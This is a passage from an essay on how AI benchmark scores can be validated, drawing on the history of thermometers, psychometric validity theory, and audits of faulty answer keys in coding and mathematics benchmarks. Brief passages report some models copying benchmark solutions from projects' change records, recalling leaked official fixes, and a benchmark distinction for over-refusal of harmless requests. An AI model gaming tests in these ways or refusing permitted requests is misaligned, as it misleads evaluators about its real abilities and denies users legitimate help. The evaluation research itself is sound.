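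The gap of 37.2 percentage points between the two harnesses is large enough to raise Bogen and Woodward's suspicion of an artifact, but it does not look like random error. Within the adapter, the difference between high reasoning effort and none was only 3.2 points, so Astra's success seems to depend much more on what it can retain than on how long it reasons before each move. What it retains is its own earlier work, so the adapter need not be supplying solutions to the games. On this evidence, the best candidate for a stable feature is the fairly narrow one that Astra can solve almost all of these games if it keeps its reasoning as it plays.

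The 62.7% average also doesn't show how much results varied between games. Suppes checked whether frequencies were the same for every subject before he pooled them, and the equivalent here is to compare results across games. A model that got through about 63% of every game could have the same average as one that finished most games and made no progress in the rest. If losing its reasoning stops a model early in certain games, as the Sol example suggests it can, the average does not describe a steady level of skill.

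A third harness would not be enough to show that Astra is good at learning unfamiliar environments in general. The physicists at CERN and NAL used different apparatus and obtained different kinds of data, but both of Astra's scores come from the same benchmark. If the benchmark's games are unusually easy to reduce to compact rules, both scores will overstate Astra's general ability. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned the environments into logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them, and this method might work less well in environments without tidy rules. Watching Astra learn to operate unfamiliar software would be a more independent check.

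The philosophical disagreement also affects how people may use the two numbers. Someone who offers 62.7% as her account of Astra's ability cannot consistently offer 99.9% as well. Van Fraassen's reply explains why, but it does not help her choose between them. ARC Prize could publish both without contradiction, either because they describe different systems or because, as Nguyen argues, producing a representation does not commit anyone to believing it. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 99.9% as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. The Next Web found that many reports, including its own, had compared this figure with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

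## The view that tests can be checked only against other tests and theory

An evaluator who distrusts both of Astra's scores cannot look up its true ability. On one view, this is normal in measurement. Nobody observes a capability except through some test, so evaluators can check a test only against other tests and a theory of how the results should be related. This seems to invite the regress in which people trust each benchmark because it agrees with another, but scientists made progress from a similar position when they learned to measure temperature.

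### How physicists came to trust the thermometer

*Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) examines how scientists tested thermometers without relying on thermometers. A mercury thermometer shows only how far the mercury has expanded. To convert expansion into temperature, its maker needs a law that relates the two, for example that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. But testing that law requires knowing the temperature at each point, which is what the thermometer is supposed to measure. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

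The choice of liquid greatly affected a thermometer's readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, gives figures for three thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26. At most one could be right, and the readings alone did not show which.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc compared thermometer liquids by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He reasoned that the mixture must be halfway between the two temperatures, at 40 on his scale, where water boiled at 80. Mercury read 38.6 at that point, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he preferred mercury. However, he had assumed that hot and cold water need the same amount of heat to warm by one degree. John Dalton argued that such mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just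 Haüy argued that they were cooler. Both relied on theories of caloric, a substance that many scientists then identified with heat. Pierre-Simon Laplace used another caloric theory to argue for air thermometers, but nobody could verify its assumptions either.

Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, avoided these theories. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree in the same conditions, which he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Regnault then compared air thermometers filled to different densities, and their readings stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out, this showed that the air thermometer was more consistent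 than its rivals but did not prove that it was correct.

Comparability matters because a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath differ by six degrees, an observer needs no theory of heat to see that at least one is wrong. Regnault even used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in the thin tubes of his apparatus. The circularity was limited because the tubes held little air, mercury was fairly reliable at low temperatures, and he was testing whether the final readings agreed, however he had obtained them.

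Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start from knowledge they have not fully justified, use it to build something better, and then correct what they started from. William Thomson later defined temperature through the relation between heat and work, without reference to any particular substance. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a nineteenth-century paper, Thomson and James Joule found that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the new scale for practical purposes.

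Regnault did not show that air expands evenly with temperature. If two types of thermometer had each passed his test but disagreed with each other, he could not have used the test to choose between them. To measure much higher temperatures, such as those in furnaces, Josiah Wedgwood had used the shrinkage of clay, and his critics rejected his figures in favour of other methods. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, concludes that each of those methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. According to Mapping Ignorance, scientists at some point had to judge whether the agreement was good enough to support further work.

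### Nomological networks

Psychologists have a harder problem because they often disagree about what they are trying to measure. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of constructs and observable results linked by the relations a theory predicts. Reasoning, for example, might be the capability that people use to solve syllogisms and number sequences, that correlates with working memory, and that is unrelated to emotional intelligence. A test of reasoning is then valid if its scores have the relations the network predicts.

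Freiesleben argues that capability tests for language models need such networks too. On the causal account, a capability must exist inside the model and produce the scores. He rejects this account because researchers have little evidence of anything in a language model that corresponds to reasoning as a whole. On the argument-based account, researchers ask whether evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. He thinks this does too little to explain what a capability is.

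Freiesleben proposes that benchmark designers start with the network instead of writing questions first, as most do. For reasoning, he suggests borrowing the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence. The middle level consists of broad capabilities, such as reasoning, each of which is a weighted combination of tasks. The top level is a general factor, which accounts for the tendency of people who are good at one capability to be good at others.

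The designer would then build a benchmark for each task and check that it gives similar results to an independently built benchmark for the same task. Next, she would combine the task scores into a reasoning score and check whether it correlates with other capabilities as the theory predicts. If it does, she can say that the benchmark measures reasoning relative to that network. Evaluators have an advantage over psychologists here because they can run the same model on dozens of benchmarks, whereas few volunteers would sit dozens of tests.

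If the correlations between test scores do not match the theory's predictions, the evaluator has to decide what to change. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, though the theory predicts that the two go together. The reasoning benchmark may reward memorised solutions, or the memory test may not suit a machine. It is also possible that both tests are sound and the two capabilities are less closely connected in language models than in people. This is an example of the Duhem–Quine problem, in which a failed prediction counts against a group of assumptions without identifying the false one.

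Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark before the network of theory and other tests it is checked against, because machine learning researchers have only recently begun to validate their tests rigorously. He accepts that changing the network instead would change what "reasoning" means. This makes the view less reassuring, because two laboratories could validate their reasoning benchmarks against different networks and so measure different things under the same name.

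### Separating what a test measures from how it measures it

Two tests may also agree because they use the same method. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that researchers detect this by measuring each of several traits with each of several methods and arranging the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

For an invented example, suppose an evaluator tests many models on reasoning and on knowledge, using a multiple-choice version and a written version of each test. The correlations might follow either of these patterns:

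| Pair of tests | Traits matter most | Format matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different formats | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Different traits, same format | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Different traits, different formats | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the middle column, a model that reasons well does so in either format, and the two reasoning tests correlate more strongly with each other than with a knowledge test. In the last column, the tests mostly measure how well a model handles a format. An evaluator who had run only the two multiple-choice tests would have seen a single correlation, 0.4 or 0.8, and might have taken the higher figure as evidence that reasoning and knowledge are closely related.

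### Accuracy without an answer key

Under the right conditions, an evaluator can work out from agreement alone how accurate each test is. Suppose three graders each answer the same yes/no items, such as whether a model's proof is valid, and nobody has an answer key. Any two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If grader 1 is right with probability a1 and grader 2 with probability a2, and their errors are independent, they agree at the rate

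a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2).

Let u = 2 × (accuracy) − 1 for each grader, so that u is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Let c = 2 × (agreement rate) − 1 for each pair. Substituting these into the expression above gives c12 = u1 × u2, and likewise for the other pairs. The product c12 × c13 therefore equals u1² × u2 × u3, and dividing it by c23, which is u2 × u3, leaves

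u1² = c12 × c13 / c23.

Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the items, graders 1 and 3 on 66%, and graders 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so u1² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Then u1 is 0.8 and grader 1's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 for grader 2 and 0.7 for grader 3. The evaluator must also assume that all three beat chance, because graders who were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would produce the same three agreement rates.

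Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly expects many mathematics benchmarks together to give a better estimate of mathematical ability, by the law of large numbers, even if each has faults. This works only if the faults are largely unrelated. For example, if three graders are each right 80% of the time but make exactly the same errors, they always agree, and the formula gives each of them an accuracy of 100%.

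Graders' errors can coincide even if no grader copies another. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and three graders are always right on the easy ones and right 60% of the time on the hard ones, so each is 80% accurate overall. Because their errors all fall among the hard items, they agree more often than graders with the same accuracy and independent errors would, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 86%.

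### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models from 31 families. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning or bias, and compared whole groups instead of checking each one against a single other benchmark, because few if any benchmarks have been good enough to serve as a validated standard. Seventeen benchmarks covered four capability concepts, and 39 covered seven safety concepts.

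They had left out benchmarks that were not in English or Latin characters, required human graders, involved more than one exchange with the model, or lacked public data or a suitable licence. After running the rest, they dropped another eight, leaving 48 for the analysis. Four of the eight were saturated, meaning the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the score range. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM, an earlier large study, probably because models lost marks for the format of their answers.

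Desai and colleagues calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the AI models, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. For each suitable pair, they also compared two statistical models of the answers to individual questions. One gave each AI model a single ability across both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. If separate abilities predict the answers much better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

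Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Among tests of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Assuming separate abilities improved prediction by an average of 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label, compared with 0.012 for capability benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Weak agreement does not necessarily mean that the safety tests are bad. Desai and colleagues compare them with the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not go together. But if "bias" covers several unrelated things, a good result on one bias benchmark is little evidence of how a model will do on the others.

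Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark ranked models about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. The gain from separate abilities was 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. Of the four capability concepts, only summarization was distinct from the others. A developer who reports high scores for both reasoning and knowledge may therefore be reporting much the same result twice.

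Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal better than a shared concept did. When they separated multiple-choice questions, free responses that had to match a reference exactly, and free responses graded by a language model, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between grading by a language model and all other scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. These figures are less conclusive than a full matrix would be, because existing benchmarks do not combine every concept with every format. But a comparison of bias tests gave a similar result. Tests of gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed more closely than tests of gender bias from different benchmarks.

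BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, may also partly measure reasoning. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. In the rankings, BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23. Companies often report no other bias result when they release a model, so some apparent reductions in bias may be improvements in reasoning.

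The distinction between refusal and over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, held up well. Researchers had created over-refusal tests because a model could do well on ordinary refusal tests by refusing almost everything. Models that scored higher on refusal did tend to score lower on over-refusal, and the gain from treating the two as separate abilities was larger for these pairs than for any other combination of concepts. A theory about what the existing tests missed led to a new test, and the scores supported the theory. Desai and colleagues found this, and the fault in BBQ, without any reference outside the tests, which is good evidence for the view.

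### Model size, release date and the general factor

Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which might explain why they could not separate reasoning from knowledge. If some models are better at nearly everything, any two capability benchmarks will rank them similarly. Kearns and other researchers have tried to explain this general ability using factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that account for the correlations among many scores.

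Kearns analysed a large set of Open LLM Leaderboard results on 19 tasks. In a conventional analysis, a single factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, and he suspected that it was partly a measure of size. When he subtracted the score that a model's size would predict on each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between benchmarks, but much of it remains after this adjustment.

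Kearns then built the structured capabilities model, which includes size and uses an S-shaped relation between capability and scores. It replaced the dominant factor with three, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns attributes the improvement to separating size from capability. But a version with the S-shaped relation and without size gave almost the same division, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the S-shaped relation seems to account for most of the improvement.

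His model also had a lower average error than the main alternative when predicting scores on held-out tasks (1.156 compared with 1.473). The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one task. The case for his three factors is therefore weaker than the case for some general influence on all the scores.

Developers rarely publish the sizes of newer models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. He took scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and tested whether its four economic benchmarks measure anything distinct. These benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. His main analysis covered 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on all twelve benchmarks he studied. He fixed his hypotheses and thresholds in advance.

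In his structural test, he looked for a separate economic factor after adjusting for release date. He would accept a factor only if it explained more than a factor from random data of the same size would. Only one factor, a general one, met that standard, so by this test the economic benchmarks don't measure anything distinct.

In his predictive test, he hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. An average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the economic benchmarks, and a set of three factors explained 81%. The three factors also did better on the other eight benchmarks. By this test, one general index misses some information that helps predict scores, but that information is not specifically economic.

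The two tests give different results partly because they differ in how large an effect must be to detect it. A second factor has to be large to stand out from random data in a sample of 96, whereas a small improvement in prediction can be statistically clear. The predictive result also depends on the method. It held for linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees, and Zhu's plan had not specified which to use. He also kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors, so he did not test whether the four as a group add information that the academic ones lack.

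Two reasonable ways of examining the same relations between tests gave different answers, which is a problem for anyone who wants to validate tests by those relations. Adjusting for model size or release date does not settle the matter, because larger and newer models may really be more capable, so the adjustment can remove part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Zhu acknowledges this about release dates. Evaluators need a theory of what capability is to decide whether the general factor is a capability or a by-product of how developers build models, and the correlations do not provide that theory.

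### Assumptions that all the tests share

A matrix can reveal the effect of a method only if the methods vary. For practical reasons, Desai and colleagues analysed only benchmarks made up of single exchanges that a program or another model can grade. If such exchanges overstate how well a model would do in a long project with no agreed answer, all 48 benchmarks may share that error, and the correlations would not reveal it.

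Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that this problem gets worse over time. A benchmark's designers have to decide what counts as evidence of a capability, so they build a theory of that capability into the benchmark. Developers then improve their models on the benchmark, and people begin to define the capability as success on it. This changes what the field is trying to measure, whereas contamination and ordinary gaming distort only the score. For example, a field might begin by wanting systems that learn on their own in unfamiliar settings and end by counting how many trials a system needs to master a fixed set of tasks.

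Regnault's wish for his thermometers to agree had no effect on the air inside them, whereas developers change their models to raise benchmark scores. If they target several benchmarks built on the same assumptions, the scores will rise together whether or not those assumptions are true.

Critics have made a related charge against two well-known summaries of AI progress. Both rose faster from 2024, but the critics doubt that this is independent confirmation that progress sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

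But developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, at about the time benchmark designers began producing many more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The critics suggest that these tests distinguish more sharply between models, so the same improvement in ability produces a bigger rise in the index. METR's set of tasks may have a similar divide between very short software tasks and longer ones. If so, the two measures share a distortion, and their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The index uses the same scores to estimate both the models' ability and how sharply each benchmark distinguishes between them, and progress may really have accelerated as well.

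The index also relies on an assumed law, as the mercury thermometer did. It converts scores into units of capability through an S-shaped curve. At the curve's standard steepness, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but change the distances between them. Mercury and alcohol thermometers likewise gave the same order when used to compare the heat of two baths, but differed on which bath was halfway to boiling. Agreement about the order of models is therefore weak evidence for claims about how fast they are improving.

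### Varying the tests and revising the theory

Defenders of the view can answer that these are reasons to make better comparisons. Regnault varied the glass and the density of the air to see whether the readings would change. Evaluators could pose the same reasoning problems in several formats, ask groups with different theories of reasoning to write them, and include long projects that human experts grade. If the results still agreed, a shared format or theory would be a less plausible explanation.

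Suppose an evaluator has four graders, each right 80% of the time. Graders 1 and 2 share every error, while graders 3 and 4 make errors independently. Graders 1 and 2 then always agree, and every other pair agrees on 68% of the items. The formula gives grader 1 an accuracy of 100% when applied to graders 1, 2 and 3, but 80% when applied to graders 1, 3 and 4. Because these estimates conflict, the evaluator can tell that some of the errors are related. She could not have learned this from three graders who shared every error.

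She still cannot tell from the records which graders made the errors. She would see the same pattern if graders 1 and 2 were perfect, and graders 3 and 4 were right 68% of the time and tended to make the same mistakes. To decide, she has to know something about the graders, for example that graders 1 and 2 are versions of one language model that learned from the same text. The view therefore needs theory as well as tests, and its conclusions depend heavily on a theory about which errors are independent. Evaluators rarely test that theory.

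The other part of the answer is to revise the network. If reasoning and knowledge remain inseparable in language models after evaluators have varied the format and allowed for general ability, a defender can conclude that the human distinction does not apply to these systems. That would be a discovery about the models and a reason for developers to stop reporting the two as separate achievements. Kalaitzidis argues that people working within a field cannot see the limits of its assumptions. The BBQ result is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim, because Desai and colleagues used ordinary benchmark scores to show that a bias test was largely a reasoning test. They could do so because the field already had separate tests of reasoning, but no such comparison is possible for an assumption that every test shares.

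Kalaitzidis's own remedy is to use a theory of the capability to work out what a system needs to have it, and then ask whether a system lacking that could still pass the test. This is useful to ask before running a benchmark. So far, however, he has demonstrated the method by criticising one research proposal, and has not shown that benchmarks designed this way are any better at predicting behaviour in new conditions.

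The history of the thermometer partly supports the defenders. Regnault's comparisons gave physicists an instrument they could use, and Thomson's theory then connected temperature to heat and work, which mattered outside thermometry. Evaluators have made some similar comparisons, but they have no theory that connects a reasoning score to anything comparable outside testing. Zhu concedes that a benchmark could pass both of his tests and still fail to predict how well a model does professional work.

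## The view that facts outside the test are the reference

For many tasks, such as judging whether a proof is valid or predicting who will win an election, the right answer does not depend on who wrote the test. Evaluators may not need a theory of how test results should be related for these tasks. On this view, they should choose such tasks and mark answers against the facts. Somebody still has to turn each fact into a question with a marking rule, and audits have found many errors at that step.

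### Formal proof

The strictest checks come from mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people write statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the accepted axioms. The kernel needs no answer key and applies the same checks to proofs by models and by people. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them a day later because a sign error had invalidated a central argument. The kernel would have rejected the faulty step, but the three manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*.

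But the kernel establishes only that a proof is valid for its formal statement, which may not match what the mathematicians meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five widely used Lean benchmarks and finds many such mismatches. Some come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. In an early version of one benchmark, a mistranslated condition contradicted the rest of the problem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem was trivial to prove.

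In other cases the original problem was wrong. One item gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, but then the left side of the equation is 4 + 25 − 1 = 28 and the right side is 40. Whoever wrote the problem had swapped x and u, and a perfect translation into Lean would have preserved the mistake.

Automated checkers raised 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the five benchmarks, which hold about 10,000 problems. The checkers could mechanically certify the fault in 398 of these findings, for instance by producing a counterexample. These counts do not give an error rate, because several versions contain the same problems. Checkers also cannot determine whether a statement captures its source, and people make mistakes when they try. For example, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrongly claim that one linear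 algebra exercise requires a finite-dimensional vector space, a condition that the formal version omits. The result also holds in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which Lean accepts.

Google DeepMind maintains a collection of 7,559 formal statements, many of them open conjectures. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), contributors have fixed 291 that did not match the intended mathematics. To find such errors, they prove simple facts about each new definition and run automated provers on the conjectures, since an unexpectedly easy proof often exposes a faulty statement. Contributors had already written the collection's statement of the Jacobian conjecture when a mathematician announced a counterexample in 2026, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the result. A formal proof then confirmed the counterexample against that statement.

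The risk of a mismatch depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests models on conjectures about integer sequences, describes the risk there as relatively low because the statements mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. By contrast, *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) discusses a formal statement in computer science that relies on forty custom definitions, including one of a Turing machine. A reader has to check all forty to know what the proof established.

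### Tests that run a program

With software, the evaluator can run the program and see what it does. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from past fixes to open-source projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. The evaluator then runs the project's tests, which the model does not see. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and should now pass, and others check that the rest of the software still works. The developers wrote the tests for their own purposes, not to make any AI model look good or bad.

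The tests were written to check one particular repair, so a different correct repair may fail them. In one example from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the tests import a function called get_annotation. The task description never mentions that name, so a model that repairs the fault with a differently named function fails. In another task, the tests cover three faults but the description mentions only one. Tests can also be too lenient because they try only some inputs, and maintainers may reject a patch that passes every test.

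### What audits of answer keys found

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each candidate, and the 500 tasks that passed became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited this set in February 2026 and a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in July. In June, Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems with short answers.

| Benchmark | Tasks in the detailed review | How the reviewers chose them | Faulty tasks | Share of the whole set |
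|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | 82 | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them | 200 or 249 | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | Not stated | AI-assisted review of the whole set, followed by human review | 147 of 350 | 42% |

The first audit found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks that OpenAI examined, or 59.4%, a figure often quoted as if it covered the whole benchmark. OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason for a model to fail, so the rate for all 500 tasks is probably much lower. The 82 known cases make up 16.4% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. The audit was also likely to miss lenient tests, since a test that accepts a wrong repair makes a task look solved and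 keeps it out of the sample.

In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, two groups reviewed the flagged SWE-bench Pro tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken, which falls between the shares these counts imply. OpenAI treats the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so the true figure would be higher if the filter missed any broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's category is broader because it also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

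The FrontierMath figure does apply to the whole set. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. It does not separate wrong answers from unclear questions, so 42% is not the share of wrong answer keys. Epoch's estimate at the benchmark's launch was far lower. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024) reported that a second review of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. If the subsample was random, a biased choice of problems cannot explain the low estimate. Epoch added problems later and may have counted errors differently, but I suspect the reviewers also missed many errors in problems that take specialists hours or days to solve.

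Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Models can thus help check the answer keys that evaluators use to grade them. The human review that followed was important because a model could otherwise replace a correct answer with a mistake that other models share.

### How wrong keys change a score

Suppose a share e of the keys is wrong, and a model's true accuracy is a. Suppose also that the wrong keys are unrelated to which tasks the model gets right, and that its wrong answers never match a wrong key. The model then earns a mark only when both its answer and the key are right, so its score is

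a × (1 − e).

With e = 0.10 and a = 0.95, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. An evaluator who knows e can recover the true accuracy by dividing 0.855 by 0.90. Even a perfect model would score only 0.90, so a higher score suggests that the model has learned the faulty key, probably because the benchmark was in its training data. The model might instead make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

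This check requires a good estimate of e. If an auditor examines 50 randomly chosen keys and finds 5 wrong, the 95% interval for e runs from about 4% to 21%. The highest honest score could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, so a score of 93% would not be good evidence that the model had learned the key.

A model can also learn faulty keys without exceeding the limit. If no model could legitimately pass the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which is below that limit and so not suspicious. The results on individual tasks were more informative, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 that OpenAI judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only that the task description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the software had introduced this parameter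 around the version in question. OpenAI then prompted models from three companies to recall the benchmark, and all of them could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

SWE-bench Pro is harder to interpret. Its top score was 80.3%, and if 30% of its keys are wrong, the formula gives a limit of 70%. But some of those tasks have lenient tests, which raise scores. These made up 4.1% of the benchmark in the agents' review and 9.4% in the engineers' review. Leaving them out raises the limit to roughly 77% or 75%, still below the top score. The models may have guessed requirements that the descriptions left out, learned the repairs in training, or looked them up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding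 that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Correcting an answer key can introduce a new bias if auditors look only at a model's failures. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 tasks, but 10 tasks have tests that fail every answer and another 10 have tests that pass every answer. If the model does equally well on all three groups, it earns 64 marks on the 80 sound tasks and 10 on the lenient ones, for a score of 74. An auditor who examines only the failures will repair the strict tests but not the lenient ones. The score then rises to 82, which is closer to the true score of 80 but overstates the model's ability.

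### Open problems

Evaluators can avoid a faulty or leaked answer key by using problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Most came from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. A separate program, Comparator, checked that the model had proved exactly the given statement and added no axioms.

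GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. One of these concerned sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that if such a set has n members, its largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works. It had also proved this in the official run, but doing so cost $405, so the result did not count.

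Another approach is to ask for an object that is hard to find and easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch has a separate set of open problems in this form, each with a program that checks solutions. Few open problems can take this form, because most ask for a proof of a general statement. The checking programs can also be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Epoch removed two problems for this reason in July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution enters the headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

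### What one success shows

One verified solution shows that a system can solve at least one problem of that difficulty. Epoch AI therefore calls AI solutions of open problems an existence proof. Nobody could produce a long formal proof by a lucky guess, and no model could have memorised a proof that did not yet exist. Failures are much weaker evidence of inability, because a system may fail for lack of time, money or suitable tools, or because the prompt did not bring out an ability it has.

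Astra solved two of the conjectures, numbers 548 and 571, in only one of three attempts each. If it had a one-in-three chance on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, or (2/3)³, and an evaluator who saw only those failures might conclude that it couldn't solve the problem. Astra also failed all 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures. This suggests that its average success rate on them is below about 2%, but it might still solve a few of them with more attempts.

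Definitions of capability require reliable success, and a model that succeeds only one time in three can achieve it when combined with Lean, which can recognise a correct proof. Someone can run the model repeatedly and keep the attempt that works. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. This would not work for a task such as writing legal advice, where nobody has an automatic way to pick out the good answer.

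Requiring a formal proof also adds work beyond solving the problem. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in 2026, its written proof took 18 pages. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find a correct argument but score zero because it could not formalize it.

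Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them in manuscripts that OpenAI released that month. These solutions show that the 17 conjectures could be settled, so impossibility does not explain why the five models failed on them. They do not show that any of the five could have solved them with more help, because OpenAI used a different model.

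A success also doesn't show how often a system succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom disclose how many the models tried. According to thezvi, OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems. Anyone who saw only the published solutions could easily overestimate its success rate. To estimate the rate, evaluators have to fix the list of problems in advance and report every result, as Adamczewski and Bloom did.

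### Forecasts of future events

Evaluators can also ask a model about events that have not yet happened. For example, an evaluator could ask for the probability that a bill will become law by the end of the year, record the reply and wait for the outcome. The answer cannot leak before the test because it does not exist yet. A test on past events lacks this protection, since the outcome may be in the model's training data or the model may find it with a search tool.

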